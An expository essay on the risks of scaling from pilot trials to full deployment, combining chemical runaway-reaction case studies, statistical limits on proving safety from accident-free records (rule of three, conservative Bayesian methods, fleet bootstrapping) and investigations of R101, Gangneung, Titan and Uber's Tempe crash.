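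The pressure measured in the laboratory depends on whether the test cell is open or sealed. When the investigators left the cell open, evaporating solvent cooled the mixture and the pressure stayed below 100 pounds per square inch. The same recipe produced more than 1,500 pounds per square inch in a sealed cell, which better represents a reactor with a blocked or undersized vent.

Engineers use these measurements to decide how large an emergency vent must be and at what pressure it should open. T2 chose its vent to release the hydrogen from normal operation, and the vent opened at 400 pounds per square inch (psi). The Board calculated that at that setting, probably no vent of any size would have saved the reactor once the second reaction began. The existing 4-inch vent would probably have been enough if it had opened at 75 psi, because the solvent could then have boiled off and carried heat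 away before the second reaction started. MFG's vent was 4 inches across and should have been 16, so it had one-sixteenth of the necessary area. Morton's had about a quarter of the area it needed.

Calorimetry should cost far less than a pilot plant because it takes grams of material and a hired laboratory rather than a reactor, a building and trained staff. Pilot batches also may not reveal the hazard, since Morton made six, of 80 to 425 gallons, without losing control of the reaction. They do show things a calorimeter cannot, such as how well the ingredients mix in a real vessel. At MFG, poor mixing may have prevented a worse accident. The Board's tests indicated that the reactor would most likely have burst if the powder and the liquid had mixed as planned.

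A test also doesn't help if nobody acts on the results. Morton's British researchers had found that the dye decomposed at high temperature, and in a 1989 memo that reached Paterson they recommended further calorimetry. Morton did not do the work. A team reviewing the plant's hazards in 1995 answered the question about a runaway reaction with "Not Applicable".

D.D. Williamson, which owned a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, applied the result of a safety test too narrowly. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) reports that the company tested one recipe in 2012 and found that it could produce dangerous heat and pressure. The company fitted larger relief valves to the two reactors that made this product, but it did not test its other recipes or find out which ingredient was responsible. The cause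 was sugar, which every batch of caramel colouring starts with.

In 2021 the company installed two more reactors and copied their relief system from an older one that it had never enlarged. Givaudan bought the company later that year. In November 2024 a vent valve on one of the new reactors stuck shut, the sugar decomposed faster and faster, and the reactor burst, killing two employees. Its relief system needed to be four times larger. The explosion did an estimated $40 million of damage to the plant and its neighbours, more than the company saved by not testing more recipes.

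### Gaps in the American rules

US safety rules still do not adequately cover reactions like these. The two main rules are the 1992 Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that requires the pre-startup review and a 1996 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on accidental releases. Above certain quantities, they apply to listed chemicals and to flammable or toxic substances, so they miss dangers that arise only when a company heats or combines otherwise ordinary ingredients. Neither rule covered the sugar in Louisville, and OSHA found that T2's first-step mixture did not meet its definition of a flammable liquid.

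In 2002 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board published *Improving Reactive Hazard Management*, a study of 167 serious reactive accidents in the United States between 1980 and 2001. The accidents killed 108 people, and more than half involved chemicals that the two rules did not cover. The Board recommended that both agencies extend their rules, but reported that neither had done so as of May 2026. By then it had investigated 15 more accidents involving reactive chemicals outside the rules, in which 31 people died.

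Nearly half of those deaths came from one fertiliser explosion in 2013, so the total is not a count of deaths from failed scale-ups. Wider rules might not have prevented every accident. MFG was already covered by both rules because it used allyl alcohol as an ingredient, but it complied with neither. Morton voluntarily applied its own safety programme to the dye process, and the Board did not find that the lack of legal coverage had directly contributed to the accident. The case for extending the rules is stronger for T2 and Louisville. The law did not require a hazard study of either reactor before it started up, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had done one.

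### Inventory, shared equipment and staff

Some hazards grow with the amount of material in storage, which rises roughly with production, often in jumps because companies buy in bulk. A full 30-gallon trial reactor would hold little more than 200 pounds of allyl alcohol, which is toxic and highly flammable. For its first production batch, MFG took delivery of 35,000 pounds and parked the tank beside the reactor. A storage tank can also fail without any chemical reaction, as a liquefied-gas tank did in Cleveland in 1944.

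A pilot often has only one reactor, so it cannot show how several affect one another. The Louisville plant had six, each with its own relief pipe, but all six pipes led to the same downstream equipment. On the day of the explosion, the other five reactors were running normally, so the full capacity of that equipment was available to the failing reactor. A power cut or another site-wide failure could make several reactors vent together. The number of possible interactions also rises faster than the number of reactors, from one pair with two reactors to fifteen pairs with six.

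The staff who take over a process from its developers may know very little about it. At Synthron, the manager, superintendent and vice-president had each been with the company for less than ten months, and the chemist for three weeks. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, none of them had made polymers before. At T2, employees relied on the owner who was a chemical engineer to deal with any trouble, and had to call him back to the site when the cooling failed.

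Experience alone does not solve this problem. The lead operator of Morton's last batch had worked at the plant for 31 years, but nobody had told him that the dye could decompose violently.

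## How much does an accident-free pilot prove?

T2 Laboratories made 174 batches of its petrol additive without an explosion, and the 175th destroyed the plant. A short calculation can turn a clean record into an upper limit on how dangerous a process is, but for most pilots that limit is far too high to justify full-scale operation.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r failures per unit of operation. The unit can be an hour, a mile or a batch, and a failure in one unit makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely. The probability that the system gets through T units without a failure is

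P(no failures) = e^(−rT)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with one, statisticians usually set this probability at 5 per cent and solve for r:

e^(−rT) = 0.05

rT = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

r ≈ 3/T

After T units without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/T.

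The solvent company's 50 uneventful pilot batches put an upper bound of 3/50 on the release rate, or about one release in 17 batches. Its factory needed a rate of one in 100 million, and showing that in the same way would take 300 million batches without a release. T2's 174 batches were compatible with one explosion in 58 batches, which is between two and three explosions a year at three batches a week.

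The bound means that a system with a true rate above 3/T would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing an accident-free record. It is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 3/T, but that probability also depends on how plausible higher rates were before the test, which the rule does not take into account.

### From 100 cars to 10,000

If a company runs 100 automated cars for a year, and each drives 50,000 miles without a fatal crash, the pilot has covered 5 million miles and the bound is 0.6 fatal crashes per million miles. If the company then deploys 10,000 of the same cars, they will drive 500 million miles a year. At the bound, they would have 300 fatal crashes a year. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the rate for American human drivers in 2013 as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles,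 which is about 5.5 deaths over 500 million miles.

The figure of 300 fatal crashes is not a forecast, because it uses a rate close to the worst that the pilot has not ruled out. Cars with very different fatal crash rates would probably all have passed the pilot. The table counts one death per fatal crash.

| True rate of fatal crashes | Chance of a clean pilot | Fatal crashes a year with 10,000 cars |
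|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the human rate | Over 99.9% | 0.05 |
| The human rate | 95% | 5.5 |
| Ten times the human rate | 58% | 55 |
| 55 times the human rate | 5% | 300 |

Cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would pass this pilot more often than not.

Kalra and Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, made the same kind of calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles an hour (Strigini, 2021). The imaginary pilot would need 55 years. If some deaths occur during the test and the company wants to show that its cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, RAND's figure rises to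 about 5 billion miles. Large robotaxi fleets can now cover hundreds of millions of miles in service, but a small pilot cannot.

A company can shorten the test by counting something more common than deaths. If minor crashes are a hundred times as frequent, it needs only a hundredth of the miles to compare its cars with human drivers. But it must assume that minor crashes and deaths rise and fall together. That assumption is especially doubtful for disengagements, when a human supervisor takes over from the software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that as the software improves, supervisors may trust it more and become worse at stepping in when they should. Disengagements would then fall partly because supervisors were missing dangerous moments. A company judged on the number of disengagements would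 also have a reason to reduce it without making the cars safer.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation rules require that a catastrophic failure be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the service life of an aircraft type. The usual numerical translation is a probability of one in a billion or less per flight hour (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*). By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe to show this, which would take a hundred aircraft flying day and night about 3,400 years.

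Two papers from 1993 made this point about software: Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*. Engineers could not convincingly show that complex software was free of faults, or do enough practical testing to show that the remaining faults would cause a catastrophe rarely enough. A system could be much less reliable than required and still pass every test that its maker could practically run.

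Adding a backup does not solve the problem, because someone has to show that the two systems fail independently, as with an airliner's two engines, and joint failures are too rare to provide the evidence. Bishop and colleagues make a similar point about the safety monitors that manufacturers fit to automated cars. A monitor may well make a car safer, but its effectiveness depends on that particular car's mistakes, so the company cannot measure the monitor's failure rate separately and multiply it by the car's.

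Western aviation regulators deal with this by asking manufacturers to show that they followed good development practices, instead of asking for a statistical demonstration of the software. Britain's nuclear regulator also wants independent checks, including statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues consider the British approach more realistic, but they note that it has usually applied to systems with less extreme targets, because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection.

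In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that we know airliners are so reliable mainly from their long service. Manufacturers change their designs cautiously, airlines fly the aircraft in large numbers for decades, and investigators study the accidents, so the record of older aircraft is also evidence about newer ones. Tests and calculations contribute, but in his view they could not establish that level of reliability by themselves.

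The arithmetic supports him. If the million ETOPS flights that Boeing announced for the 777 lasted eight hours each, they amounted to 8 million hours. Even with no catastrophe, that would give an upper bound on the catastrophe rate nearly 400 times the one-in-a-billion target. It is harder to tell how much of aviation's good record comes from cautious changes and how much from careful analysis, since the same companies practise both. Either way, earlier aircraft provide much less evidence about a component with little history in aviation, such as the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. The first jet airliners had no long record of earlier jets to draw on, and helped to create one while carrying passengers.

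### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the test results, but a company usually also knows something about its cars from simulations, design reviews and experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. An assessor gives every possible failure rate a probability before the test (together, these form the "prior"), then adjusts the probabilities according to how well each rate predicts the results. But few people could honestly state a probability for every possible rate, and when a test has no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

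Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs that they can defend. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident before the test that the cars meet a design goal of one death in about 9 billion miles, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. After the test, the assessor wants to be 95 per cent confident of the weaker claim that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

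Countless priors fit the 90 per cent belief, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test. If the test produces no deaths, this prior contains only two possible death rates. It puts 90 per cent probability on the rate that just meets the design goal, because even safer cars would be slightly more likely to finish the test without a death. It puts the other 10 per cent on a rate slightly higher than that of human drivers, because cars with that rate are the most likely to finish without a death among those that fall short of the claim.

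The assessor then updates on the driving. If p is the human death rate per mile and g is the design goal, the odds in favour of the claim after n miles without a death are

odds = (0.9 / 0.1) × e^((p − g)n)

Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so e^((p − g)n) must reach 19/9, or about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor is only 10 per cent confident in the design goal at the start, it takes 476 million miles. If the assessor starts at 50 per cent, it takes about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure.

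The 100-car pilot's 5 million miles raise these odds only from 9 to about 9.5, and the assessor's confidence from 90 to 90.5 per cent. The assessor had almost all of that confidence before the cars started driving, so the important question is whether the initial 90 per cent was justified.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in the car's safety could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car. If the subsystem contains no machine learning, engineers can verify it by established methods and check how often similarly verified systems later proved faulty. That is plausible for a slow truck in a closed mine. Bishop and colleagues doubt that it would work on public roads, where danger can be hard to recognise and manufacturers also want the car to complete journeys quickly. They also give reasons to distrust high confidence in general. Expensive engineering programmes produced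 both the early Space Shuttle software, which had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the control system on the first Ariane 5, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

A strong prior also makes deaths count more heavily. Zhao and colleagues consider a test with 43 deaths, about as many as expected if cars 20 per cent safer than human drivers drove RAND's 5 billion miles. The conservative method needs 79 billion miles to support the same claim, because the 90 per cent belief allows for the possibility that cars meeting the design goal are almost perfect. If so, deaths would be nearly impossible for such cars, and each death would be strong evidence that the tested cars do not meet the goal.

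### Letting the fleet grow with its record

Bishop and colleagues apply the same conservative approach to the more modest question of how much longer a system can run before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. In the process they call "bootstrapping", each period of safe operation justifies a further, limited period, which provides the evidence for the next.

In the simplest version, the assessor starts with some prior confidence that the system has no design fault capable of causing an accident. If it does have such a fault, its accident rate is unknown. The worst case is a moderate rate, because a high rate would probably have caused an accident already and a very low one probably would not cause an accident in the next period either. The table gives the prior confidence an assessor needs to be 95 per cent sure of no accident in the next period.

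| Further operation, as a multiple of past safe operation | Confidence needed beforehand that the system has no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | About 95% |

A small accident-free pilot adds almost nothing to an assessor's confidence that a hundred times as much operation will be safe, so the assessor must already be about as confident before the pilot as they hope to be after it.

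The growth of the fleet matters as much as the length of the record. In one example, a company runs five vehicles in a restricted environment for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months. With 92 per cent prior confidence, that record supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation. Those 600 vehicle-months would last a fleet of five ten years, but only about ten months if the company starts adding ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the margin at 15 months or more.

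If a fleet grows steadily from nothing, its total operation rises with the square of time. The fleet will therefore complete a further five times its past operation in only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the period it has already run. After one year on the road, the record covers roughly the next year and a half.

With a multiple of five, the 100-car pilot would support another 25 million miles, which 10,000 cars would drive in 18 days. New evidence would accumulate as they drove, so the company might be able to justify continuing. But it would have to learn of any accident within days and be able to stop the whole fleet.

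Even this calculation is too optimistic for cars on public roads, because nobody can have much confidence that they are free of dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues use it only as an approximation for early testing, which holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months. Suppose an assessor is 80 per cent confident that the accident rate is no more than one in 100 million kilometres and will accept a 10 per cent chance of an accident in the next period. If one car drives 10,000 kilometres in a month without an accident, that justifies running three cars the next month, and those justify nine the month after. The 13 vehicle-months completed by then would justify running the nine cars for another 4.3 months. The calculation also stops applying after a single accident, which even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have.

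Bootstrapping is useful mainly because it stops a company from making a large expansion based on a small record. It gives the least protection to the people who encounter the first vehicles, because there is hardly any record yet and their safety depends on the assessor's prior belief. If that belief is too optimistic, the error carries into the later stages. A company could reduce this problem by making each expansion depend on both accident-free miles and progress in its safety case, such as new test results and explanations for near misses.

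### Positive trust balance

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) assume that developers will have to decide whether to launch before the evidence is conclusive. They would allow a launch if the developer can reasonably expect the cars to be safe enough, even though unacceptable outcomes can't yet be ruled out. That expectation must be based on rigorous engineering and as much testing and simulation as practicable. The developer must also have a strong safety culture and use feedback from the road to find and correct problems.

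Suppose a company has simulated 10 billion miles of driving, collected 100 million miles of road data for the simulations, and driven 10 million test miles to check them. Some dangerous situations will still be missing from the road data. If there are 1,000 kinds that each occur once in 100 million miles on average, the data would probably miss about 370 of them. A car would encounter one of these missing kinds about once every 270,000 miles. If one in 340 of those encounters killed somebody, they alone would cause as many deaths per mile as human drivers do.

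Koopman and Wagner expect developers to investigate near misses and other early signs of trouble rather than wait for those deaths. They also reject the argument that a low standard at launch is acceptable because later updates will fix the faults. This is a sensible description of a responsible developer, but it is hard to use as a condition for expanding deployment. The approach does not specify how much uncertainty is too much, and an outsider cannot easily check whether a safety culture will last when a product is late or the company has a bad financial year. A regulator would probably need to turn the promised feedback into duties and limit the fleet's size until the developer has met them.

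### Changed cars and changed conditions

A company can use feedback from a pilot to make its cars safer, but every change makes the earlier miles less relevant to the current version. If the company in the 100-car pilot updated its software every month, the final version drove only about 417,000 miles. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 7.2 fatal crashes per million miles, twelve times the original bound. T2 had the same problem. It increased its batch size at Batch 42, so only 133 of the 174 batches before the explosion were at the larger size.

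If an update changes very little, the miles driven before it should still count as evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new driving a company needs, depending on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, it must drive another 19 million miles, and if 80 per cent sure, another 170 million.

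The last figure looks absurd because the old version needed only 69 million miles in total. The difference arises because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's design goal but can judge the new version only by comparison. A company with direct evidence about the new design should use that too. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to another city.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a milder change, in which a car stays in the same city but goes from driving in autumn and winter to driving in spring and summer. They assume 80 per cent confidence, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one traffic scenario in 10,000, and 90 per cent confidence that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, an assessor can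 be at least 84 per cent confident that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 90 per cent, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would.

Extra winter driving eventually stops helping, because it cannot rule out the possibility that summer is worse. In the example, the assessor argues that summer is no worse because the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14 per cent in winter to 9 per cent in summer. This evidence is relevant, but a car could still perform badly in situations that are common only in summer. If the driving had been done in summer, it would be much harder to defend the belief that winter is no worse.

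An average can also hide a change in conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping separate estimates for different situations, because a camera system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. If 2 per cent of the 100-car pilot's miles, or 100,000, were driven in heavy rain, the bound for rain is 30 fatal crashes per million miles. The overall figure of 0.6 would be a poor guide for a company moving to a much wetter city. Separate estimates show this difference, but each is based on less evidence.

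### Missing and incomplete records

The rule of three assumes that every failure is recorded. If only a fraction f of failures reach the company, the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record becomes 3/(fT), which is ten times as high if one failure in ten is reported. Fatal crashes seldom go unnoticed, but near misses often do, and a company would count near misses to avoid waiting for deaths. People can also record an event without recognising it as a safety failure, as Morton's supervisors did with their overheated batches.

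Even a complete count of failures may leave out important information about what kind they were. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to let a car carry out its planned manoeuvre or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by not intervening when there is. The paper compares an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred with one who knows only that a failure occurred.

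Knowing the type makes no difference if there are no failures, but it can matter a great deal after one. In one example, two assessors, only one of whom knows the type, begin with 90 per cent confidence that a monitor meets a target of about one failure in 9 billion decisions. The monitor makes roughly 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. The assessor who doesn't know the type concludes that about 10 billion further correct decisions would restore 95 per cent confidence. The assessor who knows it concludes that about 10 trillion are needed, a thousand times as many.

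That result assumes a small minimum rate for each kind of failure. If, for all the assessor knows, a good monitor never makes a particular kind of mistake, then even one such mistake could mean that the monitor is not a good one. In the worst case, no amount of further success restores the lost confidence. These are extreme results from a deliberately pessimistic method, and real assessors will often have evidence that excludes the worst case. They are still a good reason to record what kind of failure occurred, since this takes little effort at the time and the information may be impossible to reconstruct later.

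### Failures that strike many cars at once

All of these calculations are weaker when failures come in clusters. A hundred cars running the same software on the same mild day do not provide a hundred independent tests. Salako and Muhammad also find that if the assessor has some doubt about independence, more failure-free operation at first increases the assessor's worst-case confidence but later reduces it, because an unreliable monitor can go a very long time without failing when conditions stay easy. The less the assessor doubts independence, the longer the ordinary calculation remains a good approximation.

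Clustering matters most when one cause can affect the whole fleet, such as a faulty software update that every car receives overnight. For that hazard, the exposure is the number of updates rather than miles, so running more cars in the pilot would not increase the exposure. Twelve updates without trouble in a one-year pilot would still be compatible with about one in five being dangerous. A bad update would reach 100 cars during the pilot and 10,000 in full service.

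## What happened when safety work was cut short in the pilot?

Because a clean record proves little, the safety of a pilot depends heavily on the tests, inspections and backups around it. Developers left out some of that work in four projects that ended in accidents: the British airship R101, which crashed in 1930; an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018; a South Korean hydrogen plant that exploded in 2019; and the Titan submersible, which imploded in 2023. Official investigators examined all four accidents. In each case there were signs of trouble beforehand, but the people in charge went ahead for a reason that sounded sensible at the time.

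### The airship R101

The British government built the airship R101 to carry passengers between England and India. Its first flights, in late 1929, showed it was too heavy to carry a useful load that far. To give it more lift, the Royal Airship Works at Cardington loosened the harness around the gasbags so the bags could hold more hydrogen. In the summer of 1930 its engineers also cut the airship in two and inserted a new section with an extra gasbag.

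These changes called for a new set of trials, including a long run at full speed. The airship made only one flight after the alterations, according to Papers Past's *The Trial Flight*, a news report of the inquiry's hearings. The flight lasted just under 17 hours in calm weather, and the crew could not test the airship at full speed because an oil cooler failed. The Air Ministry issued a certificate of airworthiness on 2 October 1930, the day the flight ended, before scientists had finished studying how the lengthened airship would behave in the air. The captain received it on 4 October, the day he left for India.

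The ministry had received a warning three months earlier. Frederick McWade, the government's inspector at the works, wrote to the head of his department in July that the enlarged gasbags were rubbing against the metal frame. McWade thought the padding the works had added to the frame was inadequate, and he could not recommend extending the airship's permit to fly. The department head consulted the director of airship development, who was responsible for R101, and accepted his assurance that padding would solve the problem, and the letter went no higher.

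The departure date mattered to Lord Thomson, the air minister, who wanted to fly to India and be back in London for a conference of the empire's governments later that month. R101's builders also faced competition from the privately built R100, which had flown to Canada and back that summer. Thomson told his officials not to let his impatience influence them, and he trusted them enough to go on board, but they all knew when he wanted to leave. The court of inquiry concluded that R101 would not have set off that evening without reasons of public policy that made leaving then highly desirable.

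R101 crashed near Beauvais in northern France early on 5 October, killing 48 of the 54 people on board, including Thomson and the director of airship development. The Spectator's *The R101 Report* (1931) gives the inquiry's main conclusion, that a forward gasbag had suddenly lost gas while a strong down-current was pushing on the airship. The court reached this conclusion by experiment and by eliminating other causes, and it also had to infer when the trouble started. The National Archives' *Extract from the Report of the R.101 Inquiry* (1931) reproduces the court's reasoning that the captain could not have known of anything serious at 2 a.m., because the crew changed watch as usual.

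Because the cause was inferred this way, nobody can be sure that more trials would have saved the airship. But a full-speed run in rough weather would have strained the gasbags and outer cover much as the last flight did, and the crew could have stayed close to base.

The accident also ended the airship programme, which the hurried departure had been meant to help. MacDonald told Parliament in 1931, in *Statement by the Prime Minister*, that the government had to review its whole airship policy. Britain stopped building airships and scrapped R100, which had crossed the Atlantic twice without a serious accident.

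### The hydrogen plant at Gangneung

The plant at Gangneung was a publicly funded research project in a technology park on South Korea's east coast. It used electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, then stored the hydrogen for a fuel cell to turn back into electricity. According to *Hydrogen Tank Explosion in Gangneung, South Korea* (2019), the plant had three 40,000-litre steel storage tanks designed for about ten times atmospheric pressure. The plant exploded while it was still being tested, Lim reported the next day in *Explosion at hydrogen fuel-cell power system kills two and injuries six others* (2019).

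The electrolyser splits water into hydrogen on one side of a thin separator and oxygen on the other. A little oxygen leaks through into the hydrogen. When the power falls, the electrolyser makes less hydrogen but the leak continues at about the same rate, so oxygen makes up a larger share of the gas going to the tanks. If that share is 1 per cent at full power, it will be nearly 5 per cent at one-fifth of full power and about 9 per cent at one-tenth.

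This seems to be what happened at Gangneung. Clean Hydrogen Partnership's *Hydrogen explosion renewable hydrogen production facility* summarises the preliminary results of the legal investigation. The operators ran the electrolyser below its minimum power, oxygen in the hydrogen passed the explosive threshold of 6 per cent, and a static spark ignited the mixture in a buffer tank.

The plant lacked adequate equipment to detect and remove oxygen in the hydrogen and to prevent static sparks. Korean police reportedly concluded that the project team had found too much oxygen during test running and had carried on, partly to complete the running hours the project required. Researchers have a legitimate reason to set such a target, since they want to know whether an electrolyser will last. But this target counted hours run with dangerous gas in the tanks the same as safe hours, and shutting down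 to fit an oxygen remover would have delayed meeting it.

Low power was also foreseeable, because a plant that runs on solar or wind electricity will often have little of it. The electrolyser's behaviour at low power was therefore one of the main things a pilot needed to examine. The team could have examined it safely by venting the hydrogen until they had established its purity.

The explosion killed two people, injured six and damaged buildings more than 100 metres away. Business people touring the site were among the casualties. South Korea's Supreme Court later upheld an award of more than 10 billion won to neighbouring businesses, according to Hydrogen Central's *Supreme Court orders 10 billion won compensation for Gangneung hydrogen explosion*. Five public and private organisations had to pay. When several organisations share a project, each may assume that another has checked the gas.

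### The Titan submersible

The American company OceanGate built Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, nearly 4,000 metres down. Submersibles that go this deep usually have a spherical metal hull. Titan had a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends, which was lighter for its size and held five people. Engineers had little experience of using carbon fibre this way. Its layers can separate under repeated pressure (delamination), so a hull that survives one dive may be weaker on the next. OceanGate therefore needed to find out how much pressure the hull could withstand and how many dives it would last.

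The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, concluded that the company never properly established either. The NTSB (2025) blamed an inadequate engineering process and a flawed analysis of the hull's monitoring data.

OceanGate did test four one-third-scale models while developing its two successive hulls, and all four imploded. Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report* describes these tests in its account of the Coast Guard's separate inquiry. Implosion alone doesn't mean a model failed its test, because engineers often raise the pressure on a model until it breaks. The important questions are how far above the working pressure it breaks and whether the full-size hull is as well made as the model. A full-size hull has a thicker wall, with more layers in which a flaw can form. Crushing a model once also doesn't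 show whether a hull will still be sound on its eightieth dive.

The company's first full-size hull showed clear warning signs. During a dive in 2019 it made more than 150 loud cracking noises, and OceanGate later found a four-foot crack. The company was right to replace the hull, but it built the new one from carbon fibre as well.

Developers of deep submersibles usually ask a classification society, an independent body of engineers, to review the design and inspect the vessel as it is built, but OceanGate chose not to. OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, testified that the company fired him after he raised safety concerns, according to The Jerusalem Post. In 2018, more than 30 people from the submersible industry and related fields signed a letter warning Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, that his experimental approach could end in catastrophe.

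OceanGate defended its choice in a 2019 post on its website. It argued that classification works well for familiar designs, but that teaching an outside body about each innovation before trying it would delay progress, possibly for years. It added that most submersible accidents came from operator error, which an approved hull does not prevent. OceanGate relied instead on continuous monitoring, using strain gauges to measure how the hull deformed and acoustic sensors to detect breaking fibres, so that the pilot could surface before the hull failed.

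This argument is partly sound, because a classification society with no experience of carbon-fibre hulls would have needed time and many tests. But new designs could still be classified. In 2019, DNV, one such society, approved a new titanium submersible for repeated dives to the deepest parts of the ocean. The point about operators' mistakes did not address Titan's least proven part, its hull. Even if outside review would have been too slow, OceanGate could have tested full-size hulls to destruction or lowered them repeatedly with nobody inside. The need to innovate quickly is a reason to do more of these tests, but it does not explain why customers had to be on board.

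Monitoring could replace such tests only if somebody knew which readings came before a failure and was willing to stop when they appeared. According to Ladkin's *NTSB Report on the Titan Loss* (2025), the very loud noises at the end of Dive 80, in 2022, were clear signs of delamination. The company misread the data and kept diving. Rush had set the alert thresholds himself and opposed an audible alarm. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB*, Titan then spent the winter outdoors in freezing conditions, which investigators think may have worsened the damage.

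Titan completed seven more dives after Dive 80. On Dive 88, in June 2023, the hull imploded and killed all five people on board: Rush, two customers, the 19-year-old son of one of them, and an experienced *Titanic* explorer. A material that weakens with every dive can survive many dives before it fails, so the seven completed dives did not show that the noises were harmless, although they may have persuaded Rush that they were.

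The Coast Guard called the accident preventable. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* adds that the company's structure and internal balance of power hindered risk management. OceanGate stopped operating soon after the implosion. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Coast Guard's inquiry, acknowledged some of the difficulty the company had described. In World Ports' *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely “Preventable”* (2025), he calls for stronger oversight and clear options for operators whose ideas fall outside existing rules.

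### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo belonging to Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car recorded what its software was doing, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

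| Seconds before impact | Software's response |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classifies it as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second |
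| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it did not use her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It was also designed on the assumption that pedestrians would cross only at crosswalks, although Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing elsewhere and the operators encountered such pedestrians in Tempe.

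Uber had programmed the one-second delay because a false alarm could make the car brake violently for no reason. The worry had some basis, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind. The operator was supposed to recognise a real emergency and brake during the delay, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. If the software still judged a crash unavoidable after the second had passed, it would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

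The delay was a bad design, but removing it alone would not have helped much, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, braking needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to about 35. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, and the same maximum, the calculation gives about 23, a speed that most pedestrians survive. The software's larger failure was that it tracked her for more than four seconds without recognising that she was crossing the road.

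The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo had solved both problems by the time testing resumed nine months after the crash. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. With Volvo's braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

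With this backup switched off, the operator was the last protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and avoid the crash. It named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of risk and poor supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which methamphetamine may have affected.

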